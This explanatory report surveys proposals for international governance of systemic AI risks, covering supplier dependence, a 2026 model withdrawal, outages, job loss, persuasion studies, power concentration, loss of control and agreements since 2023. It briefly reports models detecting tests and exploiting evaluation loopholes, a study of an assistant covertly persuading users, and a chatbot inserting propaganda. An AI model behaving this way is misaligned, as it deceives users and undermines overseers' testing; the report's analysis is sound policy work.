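# Proposals for an international framework to govern systemic societal risks from artificial intelligence

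## What are systemic societal risks from AI, and what would an international framework do?

A systemic societal risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk of harm to how one or more societies function that comes from the way people build, spread, connect or rely on AI, and not only from one faulty product. An international framework is a set of shared rules, procedures and bodies that states use to manage a common problem. Since 2023, governments, international organisations, researchers and AI companies have proposed many such frameworks, from voluntary codes of conduct to treaties with inspectors. Most recent proposals concern the most capable AI models, and fewer address slower harm to work, public debate, competition and public institutions.

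Suppose hospitals, tax offices and benefits agencies in thirty countries sort claims, book appointments and answer letters with software that runs on the same three or four AI models. If those models all stopped working one morning, these institutions would struggle to do this work, because they have let go most of the staff who once did it by hand and their backup suppliers use the same models.

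Nothing on that scale has happened, but two events in 2026 came close to parts of it. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every customer, Americans included, because it could not immediately check users' nationality. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access in all regions, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions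 on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Little could have depended on the two models, which were only three days old when access was suspended, and Anthropic's other models kept running.

The failure on 3 September was wider and much shorter. Three competing American chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, went down within the same few hours. OpenAI fixed a routing error about half an hour after it began, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and some Grok services stayed down for three and a half hours (Xinhua, 2026, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*). Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, had lost a computing centre in Memphis. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) covers the company's apology, which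 suggests that other companies were running services on the same machines. By the next day no public information had confirmed a common cause. Xinhua reported that some users lost access, and reported no harm to public services.

The thirty-country case requires an event as long as the one in June and as widespread as the one in September, along with deeper reliance than either event tested.

OpenAI's routing error was a product fault that one company could find and repair, and contracts and product law already give customers some remedy. In June, the US government was worried about misuse by one actor, having learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic responded that weaker models could find the same weaknesses. The thirty countries have a different problem. The hospitals would stop booking patients even if every model worked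 as designed, nobody attacked anything, and the order withdrawing the models was lawful. The harm comes from many institutions depending on the same few suppliers. No single hospital chose that arrangement or can undo it, and its government may have no say over a decision that officials or engineers make in another country.

These categories can overlap. For example, a week-long routing error in a model that everybody relied on would be a product fault with systemic effects. But the categories are useful for deciding who has to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main scientific review of the field, sorts risks in much the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

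### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses and can fail too, and frightened depositors may then withdraw their money from sound banks. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) quotes a 2003 definition by the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott, who described systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The sign of such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together. The post praises this definition for separating the breakdown from the loss of confidence that may cause it, but admits that "breakdown" is itself hard to define.

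The financial meaning of "systemic" fits the thirty-country case fairly well. The hospitals fail together because they share a supplier, although failure doesn't spread from one to the next through debts, as it does between banks. The supplier's product doesn't have to be sophisticated, since a basic payroll program could do the same damage if enough hospitals used it.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, ties systemic risk to how capable a model is. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society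 as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer through the firms that build products on it to the final user. This wording dates from 2024. The EU amended the Act in 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, to simplify its implementation.

*Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but it also allows a model to be classed as posing systemic risk because of its reach. In practice, the first test is the amount of computation used in training, and the law presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

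Researchers use the term more loosely still. To find out how loosely, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched three academic databases for English-language work that joined AI to phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". They found 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452, which three researchers screened independently by title and abstract; 112 survived that step and 86 survived a closer check. From a rapid review of the 86 they drew 13 categories of risk:

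- control, democracy, discrimination, economy and environment;
- fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans and information;
- irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

They also listed 50 sources of risk, the conditions that help to cause such harm. The list covers the thirty-country case under "dependency on providers", "algorithmic monoculture" (many users relying on the same model, so its errors repeat everywhere) and centralised platforms that create single points of failure.

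The number 13 counts categories of risk discussed in the academic literature, not risks known to exist, and Uuk and colleagues took no position on how plausible any of them is. Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team described the list as a first version. Although the team adopted the EU's definition, their search terms did not require a highly capable model, and several of their sources of risk, such as advertising-driven business models and automated trading, do not need one. The list is therefore considerably broader than the law it was meant to serve. The team concluded that most of the risks in it build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden crash.

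Four examples show where the meanings part.

| Risk | Financial meaning | EU AI Act | Wider research meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services in many countries lose the same leading models at once | Included | Arguable: the effects fit, but the cause is a withdrawal and not what the models can do | Included |
| Welfare agencies in several countries use one specialised fraud-scoring tool with the same hidden error | Included, if enough agencies fail together | Left out: the tool is not a general-purpose model | Included |
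| One group uses a leading model to help it make a pathogen | Left out, unless failure then spreads between institutions | Included | Included |
| Employers gradually replace junior staff with AI | Left out, unless it brings a wider breakdown | Included only so far as the most capable models cause it | Included |

The definitions differ most clearly on the fraud-scoring tool. The EU's "systemic" category excludes it, though it is still regulated because other parts of the AI Act deal with particular uses of AI. A negotiator who borrowed the EU definition for an international text would leave the tool out without noticing.

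Expert bodies have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that they use "systemic" differently from the EU. They reserve the word for the effects of wide deployment and cover only two subjects under it, the labour market and human autonomy. They put biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, although the EU's lawmakers named both as examples of systemic risk. Two governments could therefore sign a pledge to "address systemic risks from AI" and mean almost entirely different risks. The broad definition at the start of this section avoids this by classifying risks by where the harm comes from and how far it reaches, regardless of the model's size.

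### Why the same few models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, so other firms and public agencies build their own products on it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost keeps the number of developers small. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, adds that the development of advanced systems and chips is concentrated in a handful of countries.

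That concentration makes the frontier an appealing target for regulation, because there are few companies to watch and a rule can specify a level of capability or computing power. But a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, while the agencies that built on it keep using it. A framework that covered only the newest models would therefore stop covering a model just as agencies came to depend on it.

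### Five jobs for a framework

Proposals differ mostly in which tasks they cover and who would do them. The Carnegie Endowment listed four tasks: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing benefits, and promoting collective security. It is clearer to count five, with emergency response and compliance checks listed separately, because these two need different staff and powers, and because states may agree to a standard but refuse to allow inspections.

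*Assessing evidence* comes before the rest. In the thirty-country case, someone would have to find out how many public services rely on which models, and whether the backup suppliers are really separate. Each government could do this at home, but the shared weakness would become visible only when they combined their answers. An expert panel can also help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": regulating too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The panel cannot settle that dilemma, because how much risk to accept is a political choice.

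*Setting standards* would turn the findings into expectations. Hospitals might have to keep a second supplier and a way of working by hand, and developers might have to give notice before withdrawing a model from public services. The June order would have conflicted with such a notice rule, because it took effect immediately on grounds of national security. A standard that governments can set aside by invoking security would therefore have failed in the one long withdrawal so far.

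*Checking compliance* means finding out whether anyone keeps to the standard. A hospital can be checked fairly simply, by switching off the model for an hour and seeing what happens. Checking a frontier developer is much harder because outsiders need access to the model itself. Verification is the general term for how one state checks that another state, or a company, is keeping an agreement. One method is independent evaluation, in which qualified people who do not answer to the developer test its model.

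*Responding to emergencies* requires action within hours. On 3 September, each of the three companies reported its own problems on its own status page. A network of official contact points could have asked all three whether the problems had a common cause, and told health ministries abroad how long to expect the failure to last.

For many poorer countries, *sharing benefits* is the main issue. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that their weak representation in the leading initiatives may help explain why talks have focused more on dangers than on development. Sharing benefits also matters because countries depend on foreign models. US export controls had for years covered the chips and tools behind AI, as AsiaOne pointed out, and the June order extended them to the use of a model. A country without its own model now has to consider that it could lose access to a foreign one overnight. The framework's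 jobs conflict here, because wider access spreads the benefits and makes a cut-off less damaging, but it also makes powerful models available to more people who might misuse them.

### Legal terms and forums

A binding agreement creates duties under international law. It is usually a treaty, and a state normally takes on the duties by ratifying it, which means giving formal consent after signature. A non-binding agreement records political commitments, which a state can ignore without breaking the law. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and creates governing bodies, and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Binding agreements do not always have more effect than voluntary ones, since a treaty can be vague and a voluntary standard can become something that every buyer demands. More states tend to sign non-binding texts. All 193 member states of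 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, though the Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States did not take it up when it rejoined UNESCO in 2023.

Six forums recur in the proposals. The United Nations includes nearly every state and now runs a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The G20 is wider and includes the United States, China, India and other large economies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, wrote an early set of AI principles and collects comparable data. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI. The AI summits bring governments together with companies and led to the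 *International AI Safety Report*. They began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and India.

None of these bodies has authority over the others. A set of overlapping institutions and agreements that govern one subject without a central authority is called a regime complex. Climate change is governed this way, and the Carnegie Endowment expected AI to be as well. A regime complex lets a small group act on one problem while a larger group is still debating another. However, it also duplicates work and leaves some problems that no institution is responsible for, and a state that dislikes the rules in one forum can turn to a more favorable one or set up a rival.

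## Which societal risks cross borders, and how strong is the evidence?

A harm can occur in every country without needing an international response. Road accidents kill people everywhere, yet each country can set its own speed limits. International rules take years to negotiate and limit what governments can choose later, so their supporters need to explain why national rules would not be enough. Three questions help to test their case: whether the harm spreads from one country to others, whether one country's precautions fail if others are careless, and whether dealing with the harm requires a shared resource, such as comparable data or an alert network, that no country can easily build alone.

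The test adapts *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which gives four reasons why states might regulate AI together. One country's AI can harm people elsewhere (cross-border externalities). Companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage). Some governments lack the means to regulate (uneven governance capacity), and some rules and technical standards work better when countries make them compatible (interoperability). The test's questions about spillover and caution restate the first two reasons. Its shared-resource question is new, though it overlaps with uneven capacity, since a government that can't afford its own model testers may be able to use another country's.

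Dennis and colleagues applied their four reasons to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from working internationally on five of them, namely the oversight of computing providers, content provenance (records of where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the study's partners, recommends handling those four areas nationally or with less coordination.

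This kind of test gives unclear answers in several cases. Dennis and colleagues sorted policy areas rather than risks. Bias mitigation scored low or mixed, but welfare agencies that use the same faulty fraud-scoring tool share a problem that each may miss on its own. Chip distribution also scored low or mixed, although control over chips is one way a few countries and companies gain power over the rest.

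Whether a country can regulate cautiously on its own depends on its size. *AI regulation* presents a simple model in which a government regulates companies' local conduct and the companies either comply or look for a way round the rules. The government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. A government with a large market can threaten to extend its rules, but a small country such as Jamaica probably can't. United Nations University warns that uncoordinated rules risk a "regulatory race to the bottom", but this is an argument about incentives and includes no count of companies that have moved.

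The table applies the three questions to six risks. The answers are judgements, and they assume that the harm actually occurs.

| Risk | Does the harm cross borders? | Does one state's caution fail alone? | What would states need to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Partly, through outsourced work | Unclear; most labour policy works at home | Comparable employment data |
| Manipulation of public debate | Yes, where people use foreign chatbots | Partly; a state can audit chatbots itself | Audit methods and results |
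| Concentration of power | Yes | Mostly, for states without leading developers | Capacity to test models |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Yes | Partly; backups help if they are really separate | Notice of withdrawals, emergency contacts |
| Linked failures of critical systems | Yes, where systems share software | Largely | Warnings about faults and weaknesses |
| Loss of human control | Yes, in the severe cases | Almost entirely | Evaluation methods, incident reports |

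A severe harm can pass all three questions and still be very unlikely, so the evidence has to be weighed separately. The main scientific review, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, covers the six risks unevenly. It has sections on labour markets, manipulation and loss of control, but not on concentration of power, dependence on suppliers or linked failures. Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had included. They intend it to complement wider assessments such as that of the UN's Scientific Panel of 40 experts.

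### Job loss

AI reduces employment when a company uses it to do the same work with fewer people and neither extra demand for the cheaper service nor new kinds of work replace the lost jobs. The harm crosses a border when the employer's customers are in one country and its staff in another. An American bank that installs a chatbot may cut jobs in Kingston or Manila, and the Jamaican and Philippine governments have no authority over the bank. Countries that hardly use AI themselves can lose jobs this way. Bengio and colleagues report that more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

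Call centres are a good place to look for the effect because their work consists of speech and text and companies already trade it internationally. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Across 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. Even the pandemic did not cause a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

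Outsourcing is growing in the Philippines, one of the countries with the most to lose. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned US$40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry's association says it added about 60,000 workers that year, an increase of roughly 3%. These figures also cover information technology and other office services, so they are consistent with a fall in call centre work worldwide. AI could be causing both. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". An early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%, according to research that Fortune cites. If AI tools help a worker in Manila serve customers in Ohio, Ohio could lose jobs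 while Manila gains them, at least until the tools can do the whole job.

It is hard to identify the cause of job losses in Jamaica's outsourcing sector, where employment fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. The president of the industry association blamed low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of available workers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The association has reason to play down automation because it wants to keep foreign clients, but the hurricane is also a plausible explanation. To separate the effect of AI from other causes, researchers would need to compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that did not, which headcounts alone don't allow.

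The fall in call centre employment has therefore been measured, but AI's share of it is inferred from timing. Claims about whole economies are forecasts. The British policy institute Chatham House repeats the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will eventually affect almost 40% of jobs, though those jobs may become more productive and better paid. It also reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's much more cautious forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by about 0.5% in ten years.

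### Manipulation of public debate

A chatbot can change an election or a public debate only if its message reaches people, it changes enough of their minds in the same direction, and those changes last until people vote or act. Two large studies in 2026 tested different parts of this sequence, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI changes minds once a conversation has started. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world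 champions, who had three weeks' notice, paid research time and the chance to win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and, in a later experiment, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from the quantity it writes. It replied with 294 words almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, by which time the debaters had had about eight hours of coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

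In the final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. AI therefore influenced donations as well as opinions, although the sums were small. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

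Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion during everyday use rather than in conversations arranged by researchers. They built a general-purpose assistant and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

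The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

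Much of the gap arose because many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks only a third had, and Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to bring the subject up more often. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The covert conversations also had less effect on the people they reached. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.067 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one. This fits well with the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, which is difficult to do unnoticed.

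The two results are compatible, because AI is very persuasive in conversations about politics but ordinary users rarely have them. The figures are not directly comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the average movement on a 100-point scale, while the 21 points are a change in the share of people on one side of a yes-or-no question, measured immediately after the conversation. That shift might fade too. Both studies took place in rich, English-speaking countries, which weakens them as evidence for a worldwide framework.

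Velez and colleagues say their result could be too low because they used only instructions, while a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive. They say it could be too high because they chose an issue on which people's opinions should be easy to move, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to recommend it. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. The June study went further, finding that AI outperformed human experts.

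The problem is international mainly because a chatbot used in one country may be controlled from another. In May 2025 Grok, an American chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. South Africa had no part in writing Grok's instructions. But as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Outsiders can therefore look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. A government can do this without a treaty, although many would need outside expertise.

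### Concentration of economic and political power

Hackenburg and colleagues explain that even if everyone has equal access to a persuasive chatbot, its supplier could decide which positions it can be used to promote, shifting power from the campaigns that pay for it to the company. They also say that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. Their experiments tested neither outcome.

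The economic risk starts with the high cost of leading models. The few companies that can afford to build them gain more money, technical knowledge and influence over the rules that apply to them. Chatham House observes that the companies behind models, chips and cloud services are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, though the main chip manufacturer, TSMC, is Taiwanese. It cites industry estimates that put the largest cloud companies' worldwide capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. By comparison, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million.

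These figures show that spending is concentrated, but a large budget does not prove control over a government's decisions. They are also not quite comparable, because a regulator does not need to build data centres to inspect them. A better measure would show how often companies got rules changed against the wishes of voters or legislators. Chatham House offers one example pointing towards political influence, the successful French and German effort to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. But those governments gave competitiveness as their reason and might have reached the same view without any company's help, so the loss of political control is still a forecast.

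States without a leading AI developer have little room to act alone. Chatham House reports that many governments in the global South prioritize obtaining computing power and technology from the United States or China over writing their own rules. Even the EU, with its large market, has yet to see other countries follow its AI rules as they followed some of its earlier technology laws.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

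In the thirty-country case, institutions build their work around a few models, lose the staff and backups that could replace those models, and then lose access to them. The June 2026 withdrawal is the best evidence on the last step. An order about foreigners ended up removing two models from every customer.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according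 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after ordinary customers had gone without it for about 19 days. The restored version has a new filter that blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests.

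Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes the letter, which Reuters had seen, and reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Most of the public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the order as unnecessary. The size of the security risk is much more open to dispute than the dates and the outcome.

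Nobody appears to have measured harm to public services, and there may have been very little because the models were so new. The case does show that a government can withdraw a model worldwide in one evening. Keeping a second supplier, the obvious remedy, may not protect against this. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request during the same month, as Sobhan also reports. A ministry that used Anthropic with OpenAI as its backup would have depended on the US government for access to both.

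Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes reliance on a few foreign providers as a strategic vulnerability, but says most countries are unlikely to escape it by building their own models. That would take chips, data centres, energy, skilled researchers and a lot of money. The more realistic choices are to build regional capacity or to keep using foreign providers on better terms.

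The June case does not fit the three-question test neatly. American caution took effect everywhere instead of being undermined by carelessness in other countries, and part of the resulting harm fell on people abroad who had no say in it. A framework for this risk would have to deal with harm from a government's safety measures as well as harm from the model. Reducing one can increase the other, because giving foreign hospitals long notice also gives it to anyone misusing the model.

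### Linked failures of critical systems

Linked failures can be worse than the withdrawal of one supplier's product. If hospitals, banks and power companies share a model or other software, a single fault or attack can stop several of them at once, and each failure can make the others harder to repair. For example, a bank that can't process payments may prevent a hospital from buying fuel for its generators.

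The evidence covers only the beginning of this sequence. The chatbot outages of 3 September had no reported effect on critical services, and no common cause had been confirmed by the next day. On deliberate attacks, Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses indicate criminals and groups associated with states are using AI tools to help with cyber operations. Companies see their own users' activity better than anyone else, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before attackers exploit it, which is why Anthropic gave the model to selected partners.

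None of this measures how far a failure would spread. Forecasting that would require a map of shared suppliers, compiled from many governments' records, and an account of what each critical system does when a supplier stops. Governments also have good reason to share warnings, because a weakness in widely used software affects every country that uses it. However, a full list of weaknesses and shared suppliers would be very useful to an attacker, so governments might reasonably agree to exchange warnings but not the map.

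### Loss of human control

Loss of control would begin when an AI system pursued an aim its developers or users did not intend. The system would then need enough access and skill to act on that aim, and a way to avoid or resist correction. In the severe version, people could no longer stop it without unacceptable harm. No country could reliably contain this risk by regulating its own developers, because a system trained abroad could reach that country's computers over the internet. Of the six risks, this one has the strongest case for international action under the three-question test.

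It is also the case furthest from direct measurement, and the useful evidence concerns separate steps. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often told test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations than before. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This is evidence about the quality of testing, and a model can recognise a test without having a harmful aim. Hackenburg and colleagues mention another possible step, in which a system with the wrong objectives persuades its auditors. Their experiments measured persuasive skill, but a person had told the AI what to argue for.

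How soon the remaining steps could happen together depends partly on the speed of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research. They also distinguish risks with documented harms from those that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". A severe loss of control belongs in the second group. Waiting to observe the whole sequence would be a poor way to settle the question, because by then it might be too late to correct the problem, but a long list of imaginable steps is not evidence that they will happen.

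Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international work in areas including model evaluations, which would be the natural resource for countries to share here. Smaller countries could use shared evaluations instead of building expensive laboratories of their own. But if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, every country that relies on the test will get the same mistaken result.

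## What have governments agreed since 2023, and what is binding?

Outside the United Nations, governments have mostly issued declarations on AI that name some risks, promise cooperation and arrange further meetings. They have also produced a code of conduct for developers, a set of company pledges and one treaty. Only the treaty can create duties for states under international law, and it had not entered into force as of 6 December 2026. The binding rules on AI are national laws and, in the EU's 27 member states, the AI Act.

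### Von der Leyen's plan

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a global framework for AI three times in the autumn of 2023, and her plan became more practical each time. On 10 September, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she told G20 leaders that Europe and its partners "should develop a new global framework". She pointed out that even the makers of AI were asking politicians to regulate it.

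Three days later, in her yearly speech to the European Parliament, she gave the framework "three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation" (quoted in ANSA, 2023). The governance pillar included a scientific body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research for governments but do not make policy. The AI version would study benefits as well as risks. The aim was "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI" (quoted in Digital Watch, *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework*, 2023).

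At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, von der Leyen proposed four pillars for governing AI in a speech on 2 November 2023 (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). First, independent scientists would get public money and access to supercomputers to evaluate AI systems. Second, countries would accept common procedures for testing safety. Third, developers would report every significant incident caused by errors or misuse, and each report would be followed up, as in aviation. Fourth, "trusted flaggers" would feed an international system of alerts, modelled on cybersecurity, where a quick warning can stop an attack from spreading. She also called for "binding principled rules" and powers for public authorities to intervene where companies' own controls failed.

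Her plan was weak on enforcement because no body would enforce rules worldwide. She proposed a European AI Office to oversee the most advanced models, but it would enforce rules only inside the EU and cooperate with similar offices elsewhere. The UN has since set up the scientific panel. The other parts of her plan are useful for assessing what governments later signed.

### Hiroshima and Bletchley, 2023

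On 30 October 2023, the G7 adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both came out of its Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency. The code asks developers to look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect those systems from theft, share information about incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content.

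The code covers many risks, including cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It also covers a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity, similar to the linked failures of hospitals and banks described earlier. But the code is voluntary and addresses companies, so a G7 government breaks no promise if a developer on its territory ignores it.

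Checks were introduced later and are limited. In 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. A G7 declaration of May 2026, published by the G7 Information Centre, commends a revised version of the scheme and reports "significantly broader private sector engagement". It also welcomes new developing-country members of the Friends Group, through which states outside the G7 support the process. More answers make companies easier to compare, and a company that has publicly described a procedure may find it awkward to drop it. However, the OECD does not visit developers to check that the procedures they describe exist.

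Unlike the G7, the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November included China. Twenty-eight countries and the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration, and the law firm White & Case lists the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among them. The summit focused on frontier models. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Its signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in light of it, cooperating where they could.

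The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) observed at the time that people disagreed about whether AI would ever threaten human existence, while problems with disinformation, privacy and security were already evident. Governments on both sides could sign the declaration because it set no duties or deadlines.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group made the more concrete promise. Leading developers agreed with governments that new models would undergo independent testing before release, according to Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute that could do some of the testing. This matched von der Leyen's second pillar fairly well, except that companies could still decide what to hand over and when.

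### Seoul, and whether companies kept their word

At the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers put their promises in writing by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. The framework had to identify the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below it, and describe what the company would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

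That last promise is stronger than anything governments had asked of themselves, but each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. Two firms could build the same model and disagree about whether its risks were acceptable, yet both would have kept the commitment. The text encourages companies to consider governments' views when setting the threshold, but no government has to approve it.

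*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published under the pledge against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate or specified a capability level at which it would pause development.

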